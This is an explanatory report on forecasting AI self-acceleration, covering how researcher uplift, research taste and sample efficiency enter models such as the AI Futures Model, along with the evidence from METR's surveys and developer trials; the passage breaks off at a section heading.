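# Forecasting AI self-acceleration when key measurements are missing

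## What AI self-acceleration is and which measurements are missing

AI self-acceleration is progress in artificial intelligence that goes faster because AI systems do part of the work of improving AI. That work, AI R&D, is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. AI already has a share in it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, cite Google's figure that AI generates half of its new code, and OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

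Researchers disagree about how much this help will matter. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that some economic models imply AI agents could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months. Other researchers expect shortages of computing power to hold the process back. Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, or how fast it will then improve, require assumptions about three quantities that have no agreed measure: how much AI speeds up research as a whole, how much data AI needs in order to learn, and how well it judges which research is worth doing.

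### The loop

Chan and colleagues divide AI R&D into four stages. First, researchers think of ideas and rank them. Then they design experiments, which means writing code and collecting data. Next, they run the experiments, sometimes on many machines at once, and watch for failures. Finally, they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. AI can do part of the work at any stage.

If an AI system cuts the time needed to code an experiment from a day to an hour, a laboratory's researchers can test more ideas each month. Some of those ideas work and improve the laboratory's next AI system. That system can write code the old one couldn't, or help choose experiments, so the following round goes faster again. In October 2024, RAND, a US policy research organisation, described this as a compounding effect in which each generation of AI helps companies reach the next one sooner, but judged the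 effects at that time to be minor.

AI can raise experiment throughput, the number of experiments a laboratory can run in a given time. Throughput depends on both labour and computing power, so faster coding raises it only until the chips are fully used. AI can also contribute research taste, the skill of choosing, designing and interpreting experiments. Better taste yields more progress from each experiment, and so from the same chips. For that reason, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast by a small research group, treats taste as the likely main driver of any runaway growth.

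A successful round mostly improves software efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a laboratory that doubles its software efficiency on the same chips doubles its effective compute. A related quantity, sample efficiency, is how little data or experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. It matters most where examples are scarce or slow to collect, as they are for research projects that take months.

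Self-acceleration can be large without continuing to gain speed, because good ideas get harder to find and new chips take time to build. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, some runs go from an AI that matches the best human researcher to superintelligence within months, while others lose speed until more computing power arrives. The fast runs usually require each doubling of capability to take less time than the one before.

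### Timelines, takeoff speed and what rests on them

A timeline is a forecast of when AI reaches a stated level of capability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from one stated level to a much higher one. The AI Futures Project forecasts both. Two of its levels are the Automated Coder, which could replace an AI project's entire coding staff, and superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In December 2025 one of its forecasters gave a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives less than a year after the Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it arrives less than three years after. Such forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about AI's help with research. When the group revised its model that month, its median date for full coding automation became roughly three to five years later, mainly because the group had changed how it modelled the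 automation of AI R&D.

A government or company can use a timeline to work out how long it has to prepare. Takeoff speed affects how much of that preparation can wait until the first clear signs appear. Institutions need years to understand a new technology and respond to it, so a fast takeoff leaves little room for waiting. Chan and colleagues list some of the questions involved, including what companies must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D, and whether human reviewers are keeping up with what AI produces.

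Some decisions already depend on a measurement. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has set an early warning threshold for automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories stop at common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to continue. The proposal relies partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss omits everything a model learns in the second stage.

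### Four speeds that people confuse

Task speed-up is how many times faster one piece of work goes with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is how many times more useful research one person produces with AI than without it. For a whole laboratory, the relevant measure is the acceleration factor, which is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. Worldwide progress depends on the best systems from all developers together. A claim that AI makes research "ten times faster" could refer to any of these, which differ greatly.

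Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 16 on code and 24 on choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish, and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the same work takes 24 + 1.6 = 25.6 hours, so the researcher's uplift is 40/25.6, or about 1.56.

If everyone in the laboratory had that uplift, the laboratory's progress would speed up by less, because part of it comes from larger training runs, which extra labour does not speed up. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, an online essay, gives a rough rule in which two-fifths of AI progress responds to research labour. If labour triples, progress goes 0.6 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 times as fast, or 1.4 times as fast if scarce computing power halves the gain. With an uplift of 1.56, the same rule gives an acceleration factor between 1.1 and 1.2.

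| Coding speed-up | Researcher uplift | Acceleration factor, ample computing power | Acceleration factor, half the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | 1.27 | 1.13 |

Going from a ten-fold coding speed-up to instant coding barely changes the result, because the other 24 hours remain. These figures hold only if the researcher keeps the same mix of work, and people rarely do. They shift towards tasks that AI has made faster. In a May note on productivity, METR (2026) separates uplift on the old mix of tasks, uplift on the new mix, and uplift in value. Its example is an engineer who writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code). AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, a five-fold speed-up, while a document still takes one hour. The engineer is 1.67 times as fast on the old mix and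 3 times as fast on the new mix. The value of the output is 2.24 times as high under METR's assumption about how documents and code combine.

For someone who allocates time well, uplift in value lies between the other two figures, so the uplift column in the table is a lower bound. The upper figure can greatly overstate uplift in value, since some people take on a task only because AI has made it quick. METR shows that an arbitrarily high speed-up on the observed tasks is compatible with an arbitrarily small uplift in value.

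At Anthropic, too, code output and self-reported productivity have risen more than the estimated pace of model improvement. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The Indian Express reported that staff who used the company's strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

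More chips or a new training method can also raise the acceleration factor above 1, so a factor above 1 is not enough to establish self-acceleration. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the best scores on its capability scale began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, arrived at roughly the same time. One laboratory can also speed up more than the field does. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other laboratories' models.

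### What forecasters measure instead

Forecasters make do with proxies, measurable quantities that they use in place of ones they cannot measure directly. Four are common.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It was a reasonable guide to capability while pretraining, the first stage, took up 90 to 99% of that compute. Epoch AI considers it a weaker guide now, because developers get large gains from later training stages and from data that other models generate.

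A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of grading. Benchmarks suit well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded reliably. They stop being useful once the best models solve nearly all the tasks.

A capabilities index merges many benchmarks into a single score, so that a trend can continue after individual benchmarks top out. Epoch AI says its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that the AECI contains more coding and more multi-step work than the ECI.

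An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) explained in a January note that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, so a 50% horizon of ten hours does not mean that people can hand over every shorter task. The measure is also imprecise for long horizons. Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

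Forecasters usually extrapolate the trend in such numbers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) points out that these trends track "easy-to-measure things" rather than how close AI is to doing AI research. The essay *Situational Awareness* extrapolated effective compute over five years, then had to judge intuitively how much of it would match a top researcher. The scenario *AI 2027* extrapolated the time horizon to a "superhuman coder", but the tasks used to measure the time horizon leave out much of what researchers do. Fine-tuning a small model, for example, is different from coordinating five projects with a million lines of code and no clear criterion of success. Epoch AI calls relying on easy measurements streetlighting, and proposes an inventory of AI R&D tasks as a partial remedy.

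Even so, extrapolation has a decent record, and Epoch AI concedes that it works well enough to be the state of the art. Self-acceleration poses a particular problem because extending a trend in past scores assumes that progress will continue at the pace people achieved with the AI help they had then. If that help grows, the old pace no longer applies, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much of any change came from AI.

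### Why the three measures are missing

A measure can be missing because people disagree on what to count, or because nobody has an instrument, meaning a test whose result tracks the quantity. Sometimes a company has the figures but keeps them private. Sometimes there is no comparison case, because AI is already part of the work and nobody can observe the same laboratory working without it. These problems need different remedies. Disclosure, for example, helps only when a company already has the figures.

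Sample efficiency is hard to measure mainly because the data are private. METR's researchers saw historical figures on data efficiency inside Anthropic, according to a list of materials from their report that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. No such series is public. A forecaster at the AI Futures Project thought in 2025 that there had been some progress but could not tell how much, and the group's model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. A lesser problem is how to define sample efficiency, because pages of text in pretraining and attempts at a task in later training are different units, and a developer can improve on one without the other.

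Commercial interest makes this gap hard to close. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on the share of AI R&D that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would be useful to a forecaster, but none measures sample efficiency or research taste, and the share of work that AI performs does not measure how fast research moves as a result.

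There is no adequate measure of research taste. Chan and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and provide little evidence of how well AI generates and ranks research ideas. They mention an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. That task is well specified, unlike choosing what a laboratory should work on for the next year. Because nobody pursues the directions a laboratory rejects, what they would have yielded is unknown, and releasing internal documents would not reveal it.

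Research speed, meaning the effect of AI on research as a whole, is hard to measure mainly because there is no good comparison case. Even the most obvious baseline, the same laboratory a few years ago, had different chips, different staff and easier problems. The definition of uplift is also disputed, and in METR's own example, uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value can differ almost two-fold. Private data is probably a smaller part of the problem. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that even Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder with access to the company's own figures, wrote that AI is speeding up its research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

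## Locating the missing quantities in a forecasting model

Nobody knows exactly how much AI speeds up research, but a forecasting model needs a number for it. The AI Futures Model shows where such numbers enter, because it has separate terms for coding, computing power and research taste. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the December 2025 version, the AI Futures Project wrote that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that the rest "are intuitive guesses".

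### From coding labour to effective compute

The model is a loop, described here starting from effective compute. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The group sets this curve using estimates of how much AI speeds up coding today and of the effective compute at which AI could do all of a project's coding. It gets the second estimate by extending the time-horizon trend to a horizon it considers long enough. That horizon is a guess, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether a month is enough or whether AI needs 100 years.

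People and AI systems then divide the coding between them. One task can replace another only to a small degree, so the tasks AI can't do limit how much the others contribute. Each coder added in parallel also contributes less than the last, so by default a hundred times as much coding labour counts as ten times as much. The model combines this labour with the computing power available for experiments to calculate experiment throughput. Adding chips also has diminishing returns, so ten times as many count as about 4.5 times as many.

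Research taste multiplies the result:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

In the model, the median human researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so they make 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. AI's taste rises with effective compute, and AI systems replace the researchers they surpass. Average taste therefore improves slowly at first, then faster once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

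Research effort then raises software efficiency, S:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

The exponent β sets how much harder progress gets as S grows. If β were zero, a constant research effort would raise S by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, the same effort yields a shrinking percentage, because researchers have already found the easier improvements. A higher S means more effective compute, and the loop starts again.

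Research speed enters the model at the start, through the estimate of today's coding speed-up. One forecaster's median settings implied that AI was making software research as a whole 1.1 times as fast at the end of 2025. Taste enters through both its level when AI takes over all coding and the rate at which it rises afterwards. That rate has the largest effect on the modelled time from full coding automation to superintelligence.

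The model has no separate term for sample efficiency. The same forecaster moved the median date for full coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly in case progress on data falls behind. Sample efficiency may also affect the taste term. In the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one reader argued that researchers acquire taste by watching experiments, and that it becomes outdated as the field changes. On that view, AI's taste can improve only as fast as AI learns from each experiment.

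### When better taste is enough

Suppose AI has replaced all of a laboratory's researchers, and hold its chips and coding fixed. Experiment throughput is then constant and only taste changes. With training compute fixed, effective compute rises in proportion to S, so taste rises as S^m, where m is the number of doublings of taste that come with one doubling of effective compute. Put this into the equation for S:

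dS/dt = constant × S^(1−β) × S^m = constant × S^(1+m−β)

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt) / S = constant × S^(m−β)

If m exceeds β, the growth rate rises as S rises, so progress accelerates even without extra chips or coders. If m is below β, the growth rate falls as S rises. Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times when m−β is 0.2 and 1.15 times when it is −0.2. In the table, both cases start with a six-month doubling.

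| Doubling of S | Length if m−β = 0.2 | Total time | Length if m−β = −0.2 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 11 | 6.9 | 13 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 16 | 7.9 | 21 |
| 6th | 3 | 26 | 12 | 52 |
| 11th | 1.5 | 36 | 24 | 145 |

The eleventh doubling of software efficiency takes four times as long as the first in the slowing case and a quarter as long in the accelerating one. All eleven doublings, a roughly 2,000-fold gain, take twelve years if progress slows and three if it accelerates.

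Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinity after 46 months. Physical limits would prevent this, and the time each round of the feedback loop takes might too. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless that time rapidly approaches zero, and training a new model can take months. Ord also describes a class of growth that models tend to omit, which is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity at any finite date.

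In the AI Futures Project's median case, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to software research takes 20% longer than the last, while S doubles much more often. With throughput fixed, the speed-up rises in proportion to taste, which doubles only when S has grown by a factor of 2^(1/m). Successive doublings of the speed-up therefore lengthen by a factor of 2^(β/m − 1). The group calculates this factor as 2^((0.315/0.248) − 1), or 1.2, which fits a β of 0.315 and an m of 0.248. With those values, each doubling of S takes just 5% longer than the one before. The slowdown would disappear if m were only 27% higher.

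### Whether data could settle the sign

Timing several doublings to see whether they get shorter could distinguish the two cases in the table, but current measurements are too rough. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency for language models doubles about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval spans nine months, while the second doubling differs by less than two months between the table's two cases. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency that range from 1.5-fold for small-scale pretraining (a doubling time of about 20 months) to 10-fold for all stages of training (about 3.6 months). The difference between the cases would be clear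 by the sixth doubling, which takes 3 months in the accelerating case and 12 in the other. But in the accelerating case, that doubling ends 26 months after the start, when software is already 64 times as efficient.

More fundamentally, the formula describes a laboratory where AI supplies all the taste and the stock of chips is fixed. Real laboratories keep adding chips, and people still choose much of the research. New chips could speed up their progress or a hiring freeze could slow it down, and neither change would show whether m exceeds β.

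A forecaster can try to estimate the two exponents separately. If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of S, so past data can give at least a rough value. The exponent m is harder to estimate because it requires a measure of taste across several generations of models. As a substitute, the AI Futures Project combined how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on various other metrics with an estimate of how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than median ones do. More direct tests of AI's research judgement exist, but they are new and still partly indirect.

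The group's 38% chance of a runaway from taste alone depends on these estimates. The group ran the model many times, drawing each parameter from one forecaster's range of plausible values, and the doublings got shorter in 38% of the runs. In 17% of the runs, they shortened at least as fast as in the group's previous model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The 38% therefore reflects one person's uncertainty about a few inputs. Because the medians of m and β are so close, a modest change to either range would change that figure a lot.

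The formula also extrapolates taste far beyond anything people have observed. Thomas Kwa of METR, who wrote up the model's equations after talking to the team, calculated that under the formula, someone nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have ideas 50 times as good, but had "no idea" whether that is right.

### Why a constant boost fades

β also determines how long a boost to research lasts. The AI Futures Project had overlooked this in the model it published with *AI 2027*, where a permanent doubling of research effort made software efficiency grow twice as fast for ever. Suppose instead that S has been growing five-fold a year, because research effort has been rising just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. AI then doubles research effort at a stroke, after which effort goes on rising at its old rate. The growth rate of S doubles immediately and then sinks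 back. With β at 0.315, half of the extra speed is gone after about ten months. With β at 1, that takes three months. The laboratory ends up permanently ahead of where it would have been, by a factor of 9 in the first case and 2 in the second, but its pace returns to what it was.

A laboratory may therefore need more automation each year merely to keep its old pace. Kwa's own model makes it possible to put numbers on this. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes it: eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, the same equation for S, and a simpler formula for research effort:

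research effort = (L / (1−f))^α × C^ζ

Here L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is computing power. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half of all tasks has the same effect as doubling the staff. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help.

At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, S grows five-fold a year, β is 0.65, α is 0.21 and ζ is 0.69. To sustain that growth in S, research effort has to grow 2.8-fold a year. Kwa assumes that staff double and computing power grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029, which would increase effort 2.2-fold a year. Automation must supply the rest. Because α is so small, the automated share would have to rise from 37.5% in January 2026, the midpoint of Kwa's range, to 80% a year later. Without further automation, the growth of S would gradually fall to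 about 3.4-fold a year. It would fall further, to 2.1-fold, if staff growth slowed to 10% a year and computing power only doubled each year.

AI could take over most of a laboratory's tasks within a year while the acceleration factor stayed at 1. A sharp rise in the automated share alone doesn't show that progress is speeding up, because acceleration also depends on β.

AI's help can also run out because AI improves only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose computing needs add up. If AI keeps reducing the computing power one of them needs, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the total, and the gains stall. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, low-level chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest boosts where results take few resources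 to check, and they call the outcome a growth spurt, a period of real acceleration that then ends.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

If AI multiplies a laboratory's labour but its stock of chips stays fixed, the effect on research depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and the fixed stock of chips caps research effort however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. At 1, there is no cap, but doubling labour less than doubles research effort.

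Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a passage in which Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research. Epoch AI pointed to US manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is 0.7, and argued that a similar value would be enough to make runaway acceleration die out.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between chips and staff in AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over this period, and the laboratories shifted towards chips far enough to give an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. However, the experiments that matter grew along with the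 models, so they ran a second version in which the input is the number of experiments near the scale of the best current model. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

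Neither number is very reliable. The headcounts include staff outside research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute over time, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every laboratory in every year. Since the second version controls for training compute, the same series appears on both sides of its equation. They concede that this estimate in particular could be "badly wrong", because it effectively assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed.

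The one-third figure is itself doubtful. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would harm the estimates only if the factor by which it was wrong changed over the decade.

| Source of the value | Elasticity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, computing power | 2.58 | 27 observations of four laboratories |
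| Kwa's model | 1 | Assumption |
| AI Futures Model, median | 0.87 | Forecaster's estimate |
| Epoch AI's comparison | 0.7 | Labour and capital in US manufacturing |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier-scale experiments | −0.10 | The same 27 observations |

Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1, software alone can produce a runaway only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better, which in the notation above means a negative β. They consider that implausible, because even a constant team of human researchers would then produce a runaway. Yet the AI Futures Model has a median elasticity of 0.87 and still allows a runaway with β well above zero.

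The two results are compatible because the models treat taste differently. In the AI Futures Model, taste is a separate factor that multiplies experiment throughput, so a shortage of chips limits how many experiments a laboratory runs but not how much it learns from each. Whitfill and Wu's model has no separate term for taste. Their example of how labour might replace computing power is more careful design and selection of experiments, which the AI Futures Project calls taste. Much of the disagreement about elasticity is therefore about how much more a laboratory can learn from a fixed number of experiments by using better judgement, and the missing measure of taste would help to settle it.

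Whitfill has accepted that the elasticity might fall over time, in which case a runaway could start and then stop. Chips could also limit a runaway by limiting the size of training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that pretraining methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and 1.5-fold at small ones. If many new methods help only in larger training runs, then multiplying training compute by S overstates what a laboratory gains from better software on its existing chips.

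### The same unknowns in other models

Two other models, Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE, treat research as a long list of tasks. As the AI Futures Project describes them, both start from an estimate of the training compute that AI would need to match people, using the human brain as a guide. They then set the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of R&D tasks and AI that can do all of them. That description has no separate quantity for research taste, so whoever sets the gap is in effect deciding how hard research judgement is to automate. Both models cover hardware research as well as software, and GATE also includes the wider economy, where AI's output helps to pay for its own development. Davidson's original settings gave 2040 for AI that can do almost anything people can. With newer data on chips and algorithms, the same model gives the late 2020s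 or early 2030s.

Kwa leaves out taste and the time horizon, and assumes that AI never automates everything. As a result, software progress can't accelerate without faster growth in chips or staff. The median run still reaches 99% automation of AI R&D in 2032, and raising β to 0.9 delays that only to 2034. The split between labour and computing power makes little difference, because both are growing quickly. Kwa intends the model for forecasting timelines, not takeoff, since superhuman taste could make the later stages much faster. Uncertainty about taste therefore affects forecasts of takeoff speed more than forecasts of when automation arrives. Kwa also notes that such a model can hardly be tested against past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

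Other analyses directly examine whether software progress can drive further software progress. Their notation differs, but each compares β, or its equivalent, with the number of doublings of research effort a laboratory gains from one doubling of software efficiency. That number is m when the gain comes entirely from taste.

Eth and Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, measure AI labour by the number of AI copies that can run. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many copies on the same chips, so doubling efficiency doubles the labour. They take language models as the best guide to future AI, use the midpoint between estimates for training and for running them, and estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months. The number of human researchers has probably grown more slowly than that. If so, β is below 1, and the feedback outweighs diminishing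 returns. They leave limited chips and long training runs out of the calculation because better software might get round these obstacles.

The answer changes when computing power is counted as a research input. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use figures from AI laboratories and give computing power two-thirds of the weight in research, with labour making up the rest. Research compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency 3-fold, which puts β slightly above 1. Because AI adds only to labour, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only a third of a doubling, which is far too little to sustain acceleration.

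Cunningham and colleagues use a capabilities index to avoid modelling labour and chips separately. By their figures, research effort and software efficiency have both grown about three-fold a year, so β is 1. Doubling software efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain per point, they take Anthropic engineers' own estimate that AI made them four times as productive and spread it over the 16 points the Claude models had gained since February 2025, which gives 9%.

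| Analysis | Doublings of research effort per doubling of S | β | Successive doublings of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, median, taste alone | 0.25 | 0.32 | Slower |
| Eth and Davidson | 1 | Below 1 | Faster |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.33 | 1.05 | Slower |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | 1 | Slower |

The β values in different rows are not comparable because each analysis counts research effort differently. The AI Futures Project discounts extra coders and chips before counting them, so effort appears to have grown slowly and β comes out low. Combining β from one model with m from another would give a meaningless result.

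Changing one input reverses the conclusion in the last row. The four-fold figure comes from engineers rating themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely too high, which would put the true return further below the threshold. But their three-fold growth in software efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, and the most recent estimate they list, which covers all stages of training, is ten-fold. Using that estimate alone lowers β to 0.48 and the threshold from 15% to about 7% a point, so the same 9% is enough for a runaway. Research effort has probably grown faster lately too, which would push β back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running AI coders had risen 100-fold in six months, but laboratories don't publish what they spend on this, so outsiders can't work out how much faster research effort has grown.

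In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose". They are least certain about the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

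## Estimating research speed from surveys, experiments and code output

Cunningham and colleagues filled the largest gap in their calculation with engineers' opinions of their own productivity, which are easy to collect. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview, one of its Claude models, raised their output, and the median answer was fourfold. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company thinks the real number is a bit lower.

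Surveys at least ask about researcher uplift itself, unlike the other proxies. Trials measure how long individual tasks take, code counts cover only one product of research, and completion rates cover only the work that people give to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. Their median estimate of how much AI sped up their work was 3x. METR also asked three questions about value, such as how many months respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The medians for these three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

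The speed answer is higher than the value answers, as METR's example of the engineer would suggest, but the value answers also differ from each other. METR had worded two of the questions so that they should give about the same result, but the answers were noticeably different. Respondents have to imagine a month of work that never happened, and their answers change with the wording of the question.

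METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median answer was 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on respondents' recall of a year earlier, and the 2027 figure is a forecast.

METR gives several reasons to think the survey answers are too high. About 2% of the people it emailed responded, and heavier users of AI reported larger gains, so a sample with too many heavy users would raise the median. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know its earlier findings on how people misjudge AI's help and lower their estimates accordingly. They may also overcorrect, or do work where AI helps less.

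METR examined the seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two value questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The sample is small, but it is a reason to distrust the 12-fold median from Anthropic's later staff poll.

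In trade-off questions, people weigh AI against something of known size. METR's median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers capture most of the value of such tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) has a better version of the question, in which the company asked its researchers what their team would trade to keep its coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

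If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, each remaining person does 1/0.6 = 1.67 times as much. This probably overstates the effect of agents, since a smaller team duplicates less work and cutting 40% of its members would reduce output by less than 40%. The estimate is therefore close to METR's value medians and well below the gains people claim when asked directly for a multiple.

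### Testing opinions against a stopwatch

METR has checked such opinions against measured times once, in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The developers took 1.19 times as long but felt they had taken about 0.8 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. Taking 0.8 times as long would be a speed-up of 1.25, which is close to the 1.3 that METR's survey respondents later recalled for March 2025. The respondents' memory may therefore contain the same error.

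The slowdown result is out of date. It came from people using early-2025 tools on projects they knew extremely well, and some of them had little practice with AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer models as causing "material acceleration". The gap between perceived and measured speed may also have shrunk, but nobody has measured it again in the same way.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to update the trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) published the raw results in February and warned that they are unreliable. In the table, a speed-up below 1 means AI slowed people down.

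| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but the missing developers and tasks are a bigger problem. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some away. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One described avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone.

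Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, a speed-up of 1.35. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the trial, the measured speed-up is only 1.11, which misses about two-thirds of the gain.

Other problems affect the tasks that remained. Developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. People who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, struggled to say how long each task had taken. The quality of the work sometimes differed, for example in how many tests a developer wrote.

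METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It also thinks the selection affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, although the missing developers may be the ones who benefit most from AI. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst tried to correct for the selection, which raised the trial's overall speed-up from about 6% to 20%. The analyst deliberately chose values for the correction that lean high.

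Repeating this design with better models would worsen the selection bias, since participants would give up more for each hour they worked without AI. Even an unbiased result would measure the task speed-up for open-source maintenance, not the uplift for researchers.

### Coding eight times faster

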